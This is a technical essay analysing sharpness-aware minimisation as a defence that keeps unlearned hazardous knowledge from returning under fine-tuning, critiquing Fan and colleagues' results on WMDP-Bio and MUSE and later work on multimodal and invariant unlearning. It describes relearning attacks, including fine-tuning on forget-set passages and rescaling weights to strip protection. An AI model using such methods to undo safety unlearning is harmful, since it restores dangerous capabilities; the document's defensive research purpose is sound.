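The theorem guarantees very little in practice. According to its proof, the second term exceeds 1 as soon as $\lVert w\rVert^2 > \rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$, for $n$ training examples and $k$ weights, and the inequality then holds trivially. With 50,000 images and 36 million weights, this happens once the length of the weight vector exceeds about 7 per cent of $\rho$. Every trained network of that size is far past this point. So the theorem motivates SAM, but the evidence for SAM comes from experiments.

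On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) cut one network's test error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. On the larger ImageNet, it cut another network's error from 20.3 to 18.4 per cent. A SAM step needs two gradients where an ordinary step needs one, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary CIFAR runs train for up to twice as long. When they randomly changed the labels of 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary training reached 48.2 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and SAM reached 90.5 per cent.

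SAM also reduced sharpness, as intended. Foret and colleagues measured the curvature of the training loss using its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At the end of training, the largest curvature in any direction was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

### From generalisation to forgetting

Fan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, noticed that the same mathematics describes a relearning attack. If the attacker's loss is simply the forget loss with its sign flipped, the best attack is the change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights that raises the forget loss most. Putting that attack inside the developer's own problem gives

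$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The developer has to pick weights for which even the worst change the attacker can then make, of length at most $\rho$, does little harm. Fan and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, except that here the attacker alters the weights instead of the inputs.

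This use of SAM doesn't depend on any link between flatness and generalisation. If the forget loss is low at every point within $\rho$ of the final weights, then by definition no weight change smaller than $\rho$ can undo the forgetting, as measured by that loss. It remains open whether training achieves this and whether $\rho$ is large enough to matter for later fine-tuning.

Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so SAM takes a shortcut. Over a short distance, the forget loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change in the weights:

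$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta).$$

For a fixed length of $\delta$, the last term is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the gradient $g$. The worst change is therefore

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

If a model has two weights and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, the gradient has length 5. Dividing the gradient by 5 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, and multiplying that by $\rho = 0.01$, the value Fan and colleagues use, gives the perturbation $(0.006, 0.008)$. This perturbation raises the loss by about $3\times0.006 + 4\times0.008 = 0.05$, which is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

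With NPO, this imagined attack is quite realistic. The gradient of the NPO loss on a single passage is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model forgets. Dividing the gradient by its norm cancels this factor, so the perturbation is exactly a small step of ordinary fine-tuning on that passage, whatever the value of $\beta$. The perturbation keeps its full size even when the NPO gradient is almost zero.

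Raising the forget loss matches a real attack less closely for RMU. It moves the activations away from the random vector, but not necessarily back to where they were before unlearning, which is where a real attacker would want them.

### The algorithm and what it costs

Fan and colleagues' algorithm starts from a copy $\theta_u$ of the original weights and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a text from the forget set.
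2. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at $\theta_u$ and rescale it to length $\rho$. This is $\delta$.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on the same text again, this time at $\theta_u + \delta$. Call it $g_f$.
4. Draw a text from the retain set and compute the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss at $\theta_u$, without $\delta$.
5. Update the weights: $\theta_u \leftarrow \theta_u - \eta\,(g_f + \lambda g_r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

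The algorithm perturbs the weights only to compute the gradient of the forget loss at the point an attacker would move them to. It then removes the perturbation and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

The method makes only the forget loss robust to small weight changes. This makes sense because an attacker who damages the model's general ability mostly makes the model less useful to himself. But it also means the method does not protect the retained abilities during later fine-tuning.

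Ordinary unlearning needs two gradients per step, one for each loss, and this algorithm needs three. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues run 125 steps with NPO, which takes 375 gradient computations instead of 250. For the RMU version, they perturb layers 1 to 7, more than the three layers that RMU updates. The method adds about half again as much computation to an already short training run, so the extra computation isn't a serious objection to it.

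Sharpness-aware minimisation uses an approximate gradient of the worst-case loss. The exact gradient has a second part, because $\delta^*$ shifts when the weights do, and computing that part involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues dropped it to save time. When they put it back in an experiment on CIFAR-10, the test error got worse, and they could not explain why.

The other shortcut is finding the worst point with a single step. Foret and colleagues compared this with taking several steps. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the worst point they found raised the error rate by 0.17 with one step and by 2.26 with five, so near the end a single step misses most of the rise. Test error was 2.77 per cent either way, so the shortcut is harmless for image classification. It is less reassuring for security, since a real attacker will take more than one step.

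A third departure from the formula works in the developer's favour. A real attacker must find one change to the weights that restores the whole forget set. The algorithm computes a new $\delta$ for each text it draws, so every text meets the change that is worst for it in particular. The average of these separate worst cases can never be smaller than the worst case for the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell_f(\theta+\delta; x)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta; x)\big].$$

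In this respect, training is harder than the attack.

### Two valleys

A one-dimensional example shows how considering the worst case changes which solution is best. Suppose the loss along a single weight $x$ has a narrow valley, $50x^2$, with its bottom at $x=0$, and a wide one, $0.1 + 0.5(x-3)^2$, with its bottom at $x=3$. Under plain training, the narrow valley is the better solution because its minimum loss is 0, compared with 0.1 for the wide one.

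If the weight can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the loss can reach $50\times0.1^2 = 0.5$ in the narrow valley, but only $0.1 + 0.5\times0.1^2 = 0.105$ in the wide one. Judged by worst-case loss, the wide valley is a much better place to stop, although its bottom is higher.

The algorithm's updates reflect this preference. The formula for $\delta^*$ gives a perturbation of full length however small the gradient is, so even near the bottom of a valley, SAM computes the gradient at a point up the wall. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight ends up jumping between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ in the narrow valley, but by only 0.0005 to either side of the minimum in the wide one.

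But it doesn't leave the narrow valley either. If the loss at each $x$ is the lower of the two curves, the valleys meet at about $x = 0.28$, and neither the jumps nor the perturbations reach that far. Training may not reach a point with a better score. Unlearning starts from the original model and stops after 125 steps, so SAM can only find solutions within reach of that start.

### Four related objectives

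If flatness is what protects the forgetting, other ways of producing it should work too. Fan and colleagues define four.

Random smoothing replaces the worst change with the average over random ones:

$$\ell_f^{\text{RS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big].$$

Fan and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. For small noise, the average loss is about $\ell_f(\theta) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill. In practice, they draw three noise vectors.

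The gradient penalty comes from the straight-line approximation of SAM. Moving a distance $\rho$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\rho$ times the gradient's length, so one can add that rise to the loss directly:

$$\ell_f^{\text{GP}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

The curvature penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step. With $v = g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ for the gradient's direction, $\mu$ for the length of the step and $\gamma$ for the weight of the penalty,

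$$\ell_f^{\text{CR}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta+\mu v) - \nabla_\theta\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

Weight averaging does not change the loss; it averages the weights from several points in training. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $n$ earlier snapshots, the next snapshot $\theta_t$ changes it to $(n\bar\theta + \theta_t)/(n+1)$. Fan and colleagues take the first snapshot at step 100 and another every five steps. Averaging adds almost no overhead, and Foret and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can lead to flatter minima. It's a little unclear which weights Fan and colleagues average, because their definition refers to a run that already uses SAM, but in their experiments they list weight averaging as an alternative to SAM.

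Averaging doesn't assign a score to a point, but the other methods do. To show how they differ, the table gives each objective's value at the bottom of each of the two valleys. The curvature penalty needs a gradient direction, which is undefined exactly at the bottom, so its values are for a point right beside it.

| Objective | Narrow valley | Wide valley | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0 | 0.1 | Narrow |
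| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.105 | Wide |
| Random smoothing, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.105 | Wide |
| Gradient penalty, $\rho=0.1$ | 0 | 0.1 | Narrow |
| Curvature penalty, $\gamma=\mu=0.1$ | 1.0 | 0.11 | Wide |

The gradient penalty favours the same minimum as the plain loss, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of any valley, however steep the walls are. This matters less in practice because unlearning rarely ends at a minimum, and on a slope the penalty has some effect. NPO's loss reaches its lower limit only when the forget text has probability zero, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and the retain loss pulls the weights the other way.

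SAM and random smoothing tie only because the example has one dimension. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically the full slope divided by $\sqrt d$. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 84,000, so random noise rarely resembles an attack. Much larger noise can compensate for this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on every weight has a total length of about 84, more than 8,000 times SAM's 0.01. Foret and colleagues compared worst-case and random perturbations of a fixed length on CIFAR-10, and the worst-case ones gave better accuracy.

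### Training to a standstill doesn't guarantee flatness

Fan and colleagues also give an argument for why SAM should flatten the forget loss. They start from the straight-line form of the objective, $\ell_f + \rho\lVert g\rVert_2$, whose gradient is

$$g + \rho H v.$$

The vector $Hv$ describes how the slope changes along the gradient, so a small $Hv$ means low curvature in the direction an attacker would take. The paper argues that training drives the weights to a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, and that $\lVert Hv\rVert_2$ therefore goes to zero.

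The last step doesn't follow. At a stationary point the sum is zero, and this gives

$$Hv = -\frac{g}{\rho} = -\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\rho}\,v.$$

If the gradient has length 5 and $\rho$ is 0.01, then $Hv$ has length 500, so the loss is far from flat. The minus sign means that the loss curves downwards there, like the top of a hill.

The other kind of stationary point is one where $g$ itself is zero. There, $v$ has no direction, and the equation does not limit the curvature. The bottom of the narrow valley, where the curvature is 100, is such a point.

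The argument still fails when the retain loss is added. The condition becomes $g + \rho Hv + \lambda\nabla\ell_r = 0$, so $Hv$ is zero only where $g + \lambda\nabla\ell_r$ is zero. Unlearning without SAM would also stop at those points.

SAM may still flatten the loss. It computes the gradient at the displaced point, so it picks up effects of curvature that the straight-line form leaves out, and Foret and colleagues measured a large drop in curvature for image classifiers. But the derivation doesn't establish flatness, so for forgetting it has to be measured.

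### How small the protected region is

Even if training succeeds perfectly, it covers only changes shorter than $\rho$, and 0.01 is a tiny distance in a model of this size. If a perturbation of length 0.01 falls evenly on 7 billion weights, each weight moves by

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{7\times10^9}} \approx 1.2\times10^{-7}.$$

Foret and colleagues recommend a default perturbation radius of 0.05 for image classifiers. In a network with 36 million weights, that is about $8\times10^{-6}$ per weight, some 70 times as much.

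Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. Fan and colleagues don't name the optimiser or the learning rate of their attacks, so take Adam, a very common choice, with an illustrative learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. The total distance is

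$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 0.84,$$

which is some 80 times the radius. A single step of the attack lands far outside the region that SAM trained for.

The comparison depends on the optimiser. Each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a gradient of length 5, each step covers $5\times10^{-5}$, so an attacker would need 200 steps in a straight line to cover 0.01. But it would be odd to rely on attackers choosing a slow optimiser.

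The direction of a step matters as well as its length, and a long step almost at right angles to the gradient of the forget loss may do little harm. An Adam step of 0.84 moves the weights less than 0.01 along that gradient only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is below about 0.012. Two random directions in 7 billion dimensions are much closer to a right angle than that. Fine-tuning on forget-set text surely produces steps further from a right angle, because it pushes towards the knowledge that the forget loss suppresses. It is hard to guess where fine-tuning on school mathematics falls between these extremes.

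So if SAM protects against real attacks, its benefit must extend well beyond the region it trained on. This can happen if the two valleys keep their shapes further out. At a distance of 0.8, eight times the radius in that example, the loss would be 32 in the narrow valley and 0.42 in the wide one, so choosing the wide valley based on losses within 0.1 would also help at 0.8. But SAM takes no account of losses beyond 0.1, so if the loss in the wide valley rose sharply at 0.2, SAM would not detect it.

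SAM may also help for a reason mostly unrelated to the local shape of the loss surface, such as moving the weights farther from their original values. Examining the objective would not distinguish between these explanations.

Rounding can also erase the perturbation. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Adding $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to a weight of that size and rounding gives the old weight back. An evenly spread perturbation would mostly disappear, and the algorithm would compute nearly the same gradient twice. Real gradients are uneven, so some weights would still move, but anyone reproducing the method should check that the perturbation survives rounding.

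### One model, flat or sharp

A more basic objection to sharpness predates SAM. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed how to make a network's loss look sharper without changing what the network does.

Their argument uses rectifier units, which pass a positive input through and turn a negative one into zero. The smallest such network is $y = \theta_2\max(\theta_1 x, 0)$. Multiplying $\theta_1$ by a positive number and dividing $\theta_2$ by the same number leaves every output unchanged, so the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ describe the same function.

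A weight change of length 0.1 from $(1, 1)$ keeps the product $\theta_1\theta_2$, on which the output depends, between about 0.86 and 1.15. From $(10, 0.1)$, a change of the same length can reduce the second weight to zero, which makes the output zero, or raise it to 0.2, which doubles the output.

Dinh and colleagues prove this for larger rectifier networks and for several definitions of sharpness, including the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights, which is close to what SAM minimises. For this last definition, they shrink the first layer until its norm equals that distance and enlarge the second to compensate. The region around the weights then contains a network whose first layer is all zeros, which gives the same output for every input.

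With weight normalisation, which stores each set of weights as a length and a direction, one can also do the opposite and make a minimum look as flat as one likes. A developer could then get an excellent sharpness score without changing the model's behaviour.

As in simple rectifier networks, some weights in a language model can be rescaled without changing its output. In a transformer's attention layers, for instance, the scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling.

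Researchers have replied by changing how they measure distance. Adaptive SAM, introduced in *ASAM* (2021), limits the relative change of each weight, so that large weights can move further than small ones. The perturbation becomes

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{w^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\lVert w\,\nabla L(w)\rVert_2},$$

with all products taken weight by weight. As *SAMSON* (2022) puts it geometrically, the region changes from a sphere to an ellipsoid. In the small network with $\rho = 0.1$, this raises both weights by about 7 per cent of their size, whether they start at $(1, 1)$ or at $(10, 0.1)$. The product goes to 1.15 in both cases, so the two descriptions of the function now count as equally sharp.

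A more general reply is to measure distance by how much the model's predictions change. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the paradox comes from implicitly using ordinary distance in every coordinate system, and that it disappears if one states the measure of distance and converts it along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each weight, and proves that the resulting sharpness does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

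For unlearning, the objection is weaker when the fine-tuning is benign and stronger when it is a deliberate attack. Someone who downloads a model normally trains it in the coordinates the developer published, so sharpness in those coordinates does affect how fine-tuning will go. Reducing it therefore helps against benign fine-tuning, where nobody will rescale the weights. A deliberate attacker, however, can easily rescale the layers before starting, without reducing the model's ability, and so remove any protection that came only from the scale of the weights. Developers worried about such attackers should want an objective that ignores scale, which none of Fan and colleagues' variants is designed to do.

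### What the dispute over generalisation adds

Researchers still dispute whether flat minima generalise better. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that sharp minima which generalise well can be constructed, but argues that sharpness and test error are correlated in practice. It cites a comparison of more than 40 measures in which those based on sharpness were among the best predictors of generalisation.

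Later results make the broad claim that flatter is better look doubtful. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures immune to rescaling predict generalisation poorly when all models are compared together, and that the correlation is much lower for vision transformers. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the minima networks reach with large datasets look sharp when measured on smaller datasets, yet generalise better than any of the flat minima in its experiments.

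Most of this doesn't apply to unlearning, where the defence depends on the forgetting surviving a change in the weights, not on performance on new data. One result is still relevant. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied small rectifier networks and found cases where some of the flattest solutions generalise badly but algorithms like SAM still find good ones. Flatness can't fully explain SAM's success in those cases.

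The same could be true of forgetting. If a SAM-trained model resists relearning, that shows SAM helps, but not that a steep forget loss caused the knowledge to return in models trained without it. Measuring the forget loss along the fine-tuning path, with and without SAM, would help settle this.

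## What the smoothing experiments found

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) slowed relearning but did not prevent it. An NPO model trained with SAM regained clearly less of what it had forgotten than one trained without it. For RMU, the improvement was small.

### Relearning hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio, with and without SAM, and then fine-tuned each model on passages from the forget set. They strengthened this attack either by using more passages, up to 60, or by training on the same 20 up to three times. The scores are averages over five random trials.

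Before any attack, plain NPO has a forget quality of 0.74, which is 0.38 above the original model's 0.36. The last two columns of the table show how much of that 0.38 remains after the attack.

| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM | Left with NPO | Left with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 | 55% | 89% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 0.39 | 0.50 | 8% | 37% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 | 3% | 24% |
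| 20 examples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 3% | 61% |

After 60 examples, the plain NPO model answers 63 per cent of the questions correctly and the SAM model 55 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the original model. SAM makes a real difference, but the model still recovers most of its biology knowledge.

Interpolating between the measurements in the table suggests that SAM makes the attacker collect roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much text. Plain NPO falls to 0.50 after about 28 examples, and the SAM model after 40. Plain NPO falls to 0.45 after about 33 examples, and the SAM model after 60. The difference might matter to an attacker who can find only a handful of relevant passages, but hardly to one with a few hundred. Fan and colleagues overstate the result when they write, in their lay summary for the ICML conference page, that the method "stops relearning".

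In the last two rows of the table, the model is fine-tuned on 60 passages, counting repeats, either in three passes through 20 examples or in one pass through 60. Plain NPO ends at 0.37 either way, because it has almost no forgetting left to lose. The SAM model ends at 0.59 when the passages repeat and at 0.45 when they are all different, so new text undoes much more of its forgetting than repeated text does.

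At least two explanations are possible. Once the model has fitted a passage, later passes over it may produce smaller gradients and move the weights less. Alternatively, the extra 40 passages may contain answers to some of the test questions, in which case the attack is partly teaching the model those answers. Splitting the forget set as Deeb and Roger did would help distinguish between these explanations.

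The tables have no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much the result depends on which passages the attacker draws. The test also adds some noise, because WMDP-Bio has a finite number of questions. With 1,273 questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.02. The gaps between NPO with and without SAM range from 0.08 to 0.22, too large for this noise to plausibly explain.

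### Other ways of smoothing

Fan and colleagues also tried NPO with each of their four alternatives to SAM, and added SAM to gradient difference. They conclude that smoothing consistently makes models more resistant to relearning. Smoothing also made the models harder to jailbreak with adversarial prompts.

The most surprising result is that random smoothing ties with SAM at 40 examples, with a forget quality of 0.50. Random noise rarely resembles an attack, so SAM should have had a clear advantage. The noise may be large enough to make up for the poor match, or both methods may help for a reason that has little to do with simulating the attack.

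Earlier proofs showed that SAM generalises better because it avoids memorising noise. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) show that SAM loses this property when it fits the forget set, so the usual explanation for its success in image classification can't simply carry over to unlearning.

### Why RMU gains so little

With RMU, 60 relearning examples bring forget quality down to 0.36 without SAM and 0.40 with it. The original model also scores 0.36, so without SAM, relearning undoes all of RMU's measured effect. SAM's score is only 0.04 higher, about two standard errors of the test, and I would not rely on so small a gain as a defence.

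Fan and colleagues attributed this to RMU updating only three layers, while the relearning attack changes all 32. They therefore tested perturbing more layers than RMU updates and settled on layers 1 to 7.

RMU's own loss explains why widening the perturbation can't go much further. The loss depends on the activations at one early layer, and changing a later layer has no effect on activations that the model has already computed. If $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of layer $k$ and RMU measures the activations at layer 7, then

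$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\,\ell_f = 0 \qquad \text{for } k = 8, \dots, 32.$$

SAM builds its perturbation from this gradient, so it is zero in the last 25 layers, whatever perturbation the developer allows. But if the scrambled activations still carry some information about the question, an attacker can train those layers to use it, which SAM does not simulate during unlearning.

NPO doesn't have this problem because its loss depends on the model's final output, which every layer affects. To give RMU similar protection, a developer would probably need to add a second forget loss that measures either the output or activations near the end of the network.

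### Copyrighted text and the perturbation radius

The benefit is also modest on MUSE News, where the original model scores 58.29 on verbatim memorisation. After unlearning and relearning, the score returns to 56.57 with plain NPO (97 per cent of the original) and to 51.47 with SAM (88 per cent), so the SAM model also reproduces most of what it had memorised.

This is hard to compare with the biology result. Fan and colleagues give different numbers of relearning examples for MUSE in the text and in a figure caption, so the strength of the attack is unclear. Verbatim memorisation is also easier to teach than general biology, because fine-tuning on an article trains the model to reproduce it.

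A developer can't keep raising the perturbation radius $\rho$ to get more protection without losing the abilities that unlearning was supposed to spare. When Fan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1, the model still forgot the text completely before the attack, but its utility score dropped to 23.91 on a scale of 0 to 100.

A plausible reason is that SAM keeps NPO's updates strong for longer. NPO pushes a passage's probability down with less force as the passage becomes less likely, but SAM computes this force at the perturbed weights, where the passage is more likely. A larger perturbation radius strengthens this effect, and the extra force can damage other knowledge.

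This suggests that SAM may work simply by unlearning more strongly, rather than by finding a flatter solution. Forget quality measured before an attack can't show this, because it levels off at about 0.75 once the model is guessing, even if the forget loss keeps falling. A good control would be to train plain NPO for longer, or with a heavier weight on forgetting, until its forget loss matches the SAM model's. If the two models then relearned at the same speed, flatness would explain little of SAM's success.

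### What the forgetting costs

The NPO models, with or without smoothing, score between 0.42 and 0.46 on MMLU. The original model scores about 0.58 and random guessing would score 0.25, so the NPO models have lost between 36 and 48 per cent of the original's accuracy above chance. RMU scores 0.57, which preserves nearly all of that accuracy.

Most of this loss comes from NPO, which scores 0.44 even without SAM. Developers still have to choose between the method that gains most from smoothing but badly damages the model, and one that does little damage but gains almost nothing.

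Some of the sample answers that Fan and colleagues print are degenerate text. This isn't very surprising, because NPO trains the model to make certain answers unlikely but not to give any particular answer instead. A company would want its model to decline politely or admit that it doesn't know.

The damage also makes the relearning result harder to interpret. If unlearning has partly broken the model, a little fine-tuning on fluent scientific text may repair its general ability along with its knowledge of biology. Measuring MMLU again after the attack would show how much of the recovery comes from repaired general ability.

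### What the loss plots can show

Fan and colleagues also plot the loss surface around the unlearned weights, as evidence that smoothing flattens it. They draw two random directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ with Gaussian entries and compute the loss at

$$\theta_u + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$$

for a range of values of $a$ and $b$. The result is a surface that one can look at, which is useful given that nobody can picture billions of dimensions. But a random direction gives a poor view of the few directions that an attacker would choose.

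Suppose the loss has curvature 1,000 in 100 directions and is perfectly flat in all the others. If one moves every weight by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the loss rises on average by

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.001^2 \times (100 \times 1000) = 0.05.$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, this move has a length of about 84. A move of length 0.1 along just one of the steep directions raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 1000 \times 0.1^2 = 5$, a hundred times as much as the longer move does. The surface would look almost flat in the plot even though the model would be extremely fragile.

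The plots can detect a change in the average curvature over all directions. Random smoothing penalises roughly this average, so the plots suit it better than they suit SAM, which penalises sharpness in one bad direction. A surface that looks flatter after SAM is some evidence that SAM changed the landscape, but weak evidence that the model will resist relearning.

### Hallucinations in multimodal models

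In January 2026, *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended the use of SAM in unlearning to models that take images as well as text. It uses SAM to remove object hallucinations, which are mentions of things that aren't in the picture. The experiment therefore tests whether SAM can make the suppression of a behaviour last, not whether it can hide dangerous facts.

They build on EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that finds its own training data. EFUF uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to sort the phrases in a caption. Phrases with low scores count as hallucinations and those with high scores as accurate. Training then makes the first kind less likely and the second kind more likely, with a third loss on whole captions to preserve fluency. Fang and colleagues call their version SARE, and it adds the SAM perturbation to the first loss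 only:

$$\min_\phi\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} \lambda_1 L_{\text{neg}}(\phi+\epsilon) + L_{\text{pos}}(\phi) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{sent}}(\phi).$$

$L_{\text{neg}}$ is the ordinary training loss on hallucinated phrases with its sign flipped, so this is SAM applied to gradient ascent. Training updates only $\phi$, the weights of the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

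Fang and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts by fine-tuning the unlearned models on 60, 100 or 140 samples of the data that had induced the hallucinations. In a heavier test, they fine-tuned on about 10,000 samples from the original training data using LoRA, which saves compute by training small matrices added to the network. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the image.

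| | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| 60 samples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| 100 samples | 46.5 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| 140 samples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, fine-tuning on 140 samples undoes 93 per cent of EFUF's improvement and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, EFUF keeps 40 per cent of its improvement and SARE keeps 74 per cent. SARE's results are better than those SAM achieved on hazardous biology. A SARE training step takes only 1.07 times as long as an EFUF step, because the model can reuse its encoding of the image and few weights need gradients.

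The difference may be partly due to the size of the region in which SAM protects the model. Fang and colleagues use a radius of 0.05 for LLaVA's connecting layers, which have about 21 million weights. That is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ per weight, some 90 times as much as in the Zephyr experiments. With the Adam optimiser and their learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first training step has a length of about 0.046, so an attack that trains the same layers at the same rate would still be inside the region after one step. In Zephyr, a comparable step would be about 80 times as long as the radius.

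The two methods differ less in human judgements than in the automatic score. People checked 100 captions from each model and found hallucinations in 42 from the original LLaVA, 24 after EFUF and 29 after relearning with 140 samples. EFUF therefore kept most of its improvement in the human check, although its automatic score had nearly returned to its level before unlearning. SARE had 21 both before and after relearning. With only 100 captions per model, differences of five or eight are weak evidence.

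The method is also oddly sensitive to its settings. In a separate comparison on LLaVA, the automatic hallucination rate was 44.0 per cent at $\rho = 0.01$, 29.1 at 0.05, 29.5 at 0.10 and 50.2 at 0.15. The last figure is slightly worse than the original model's, so the unlearning failed completely at that setting. Raising the weight $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 had the same effect, even though a higher weight puts more emphasis on removing hallucinations. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of the model's output distribution, but the fluency scores in both cases are close to those of the original LLaVA, which suggests instead that the model barely changed.

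The default settings give 29.1 per cent in this comparison and 34.4 per cent in the main results. With 1,600 test images, the standard error is a little over one percentage point, so chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repeating the training would show whether results vary this much between runs. The comparison also measures hallucinations only before relearning, so a developer can't use it to find the radius that gives the most lasting protection.

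Fang and colleagues used the loss of performance after fine-tuning as a proxy for sharpness, which they considered too computationally demanding to measure in models of this size. This proxy measures how durable the unlearning is, but it can't establish that flatness made it durable.

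## Penalising sensitivity to an unrelated task

SAM prepares a model for the worst small change to its weights, whatever the cause. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), from Wang and colleagues, prepares it specifically for fine-tuning on another task. ILU computes its penalty on one dataset, such as GSM8K, in the hope that the forgetting will survive fine-tuning on others too. The penalty comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) developed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to stop predictors failing on data unlike their training data.

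### Cows on the beach

A classifier trained to tell cows from camels may learn to tell grass from sand instead, because most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. It will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping photographs from different sources apart during training. If 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Each source is one environment, and IRM looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment.

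To write this down, split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. IRM then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e.$$

The problem has two levels because the constraint itself involves finding the best classifier in each environment for given features. $\Phi$ must make the same classifier best in every environment. Features that include the grass violate this constraint because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries.

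Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. The colour predicts it 80 or 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training relied on colour and scored 17.1 per cent on the test. IRM scored 66.9 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network given only grey images.

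### From two levels to one multiplier

Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean finding the best classifiers again after every change to $\Phi$, so Arjovsky and colleagues turned the constraint into a penalty. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment doesn't work as this penalty. As the representation shrinks a misleading feature towards zero, the best classifier's coefficient on that feature grows to compensate, which makes the penalty discontinuous at the representation that training should find.

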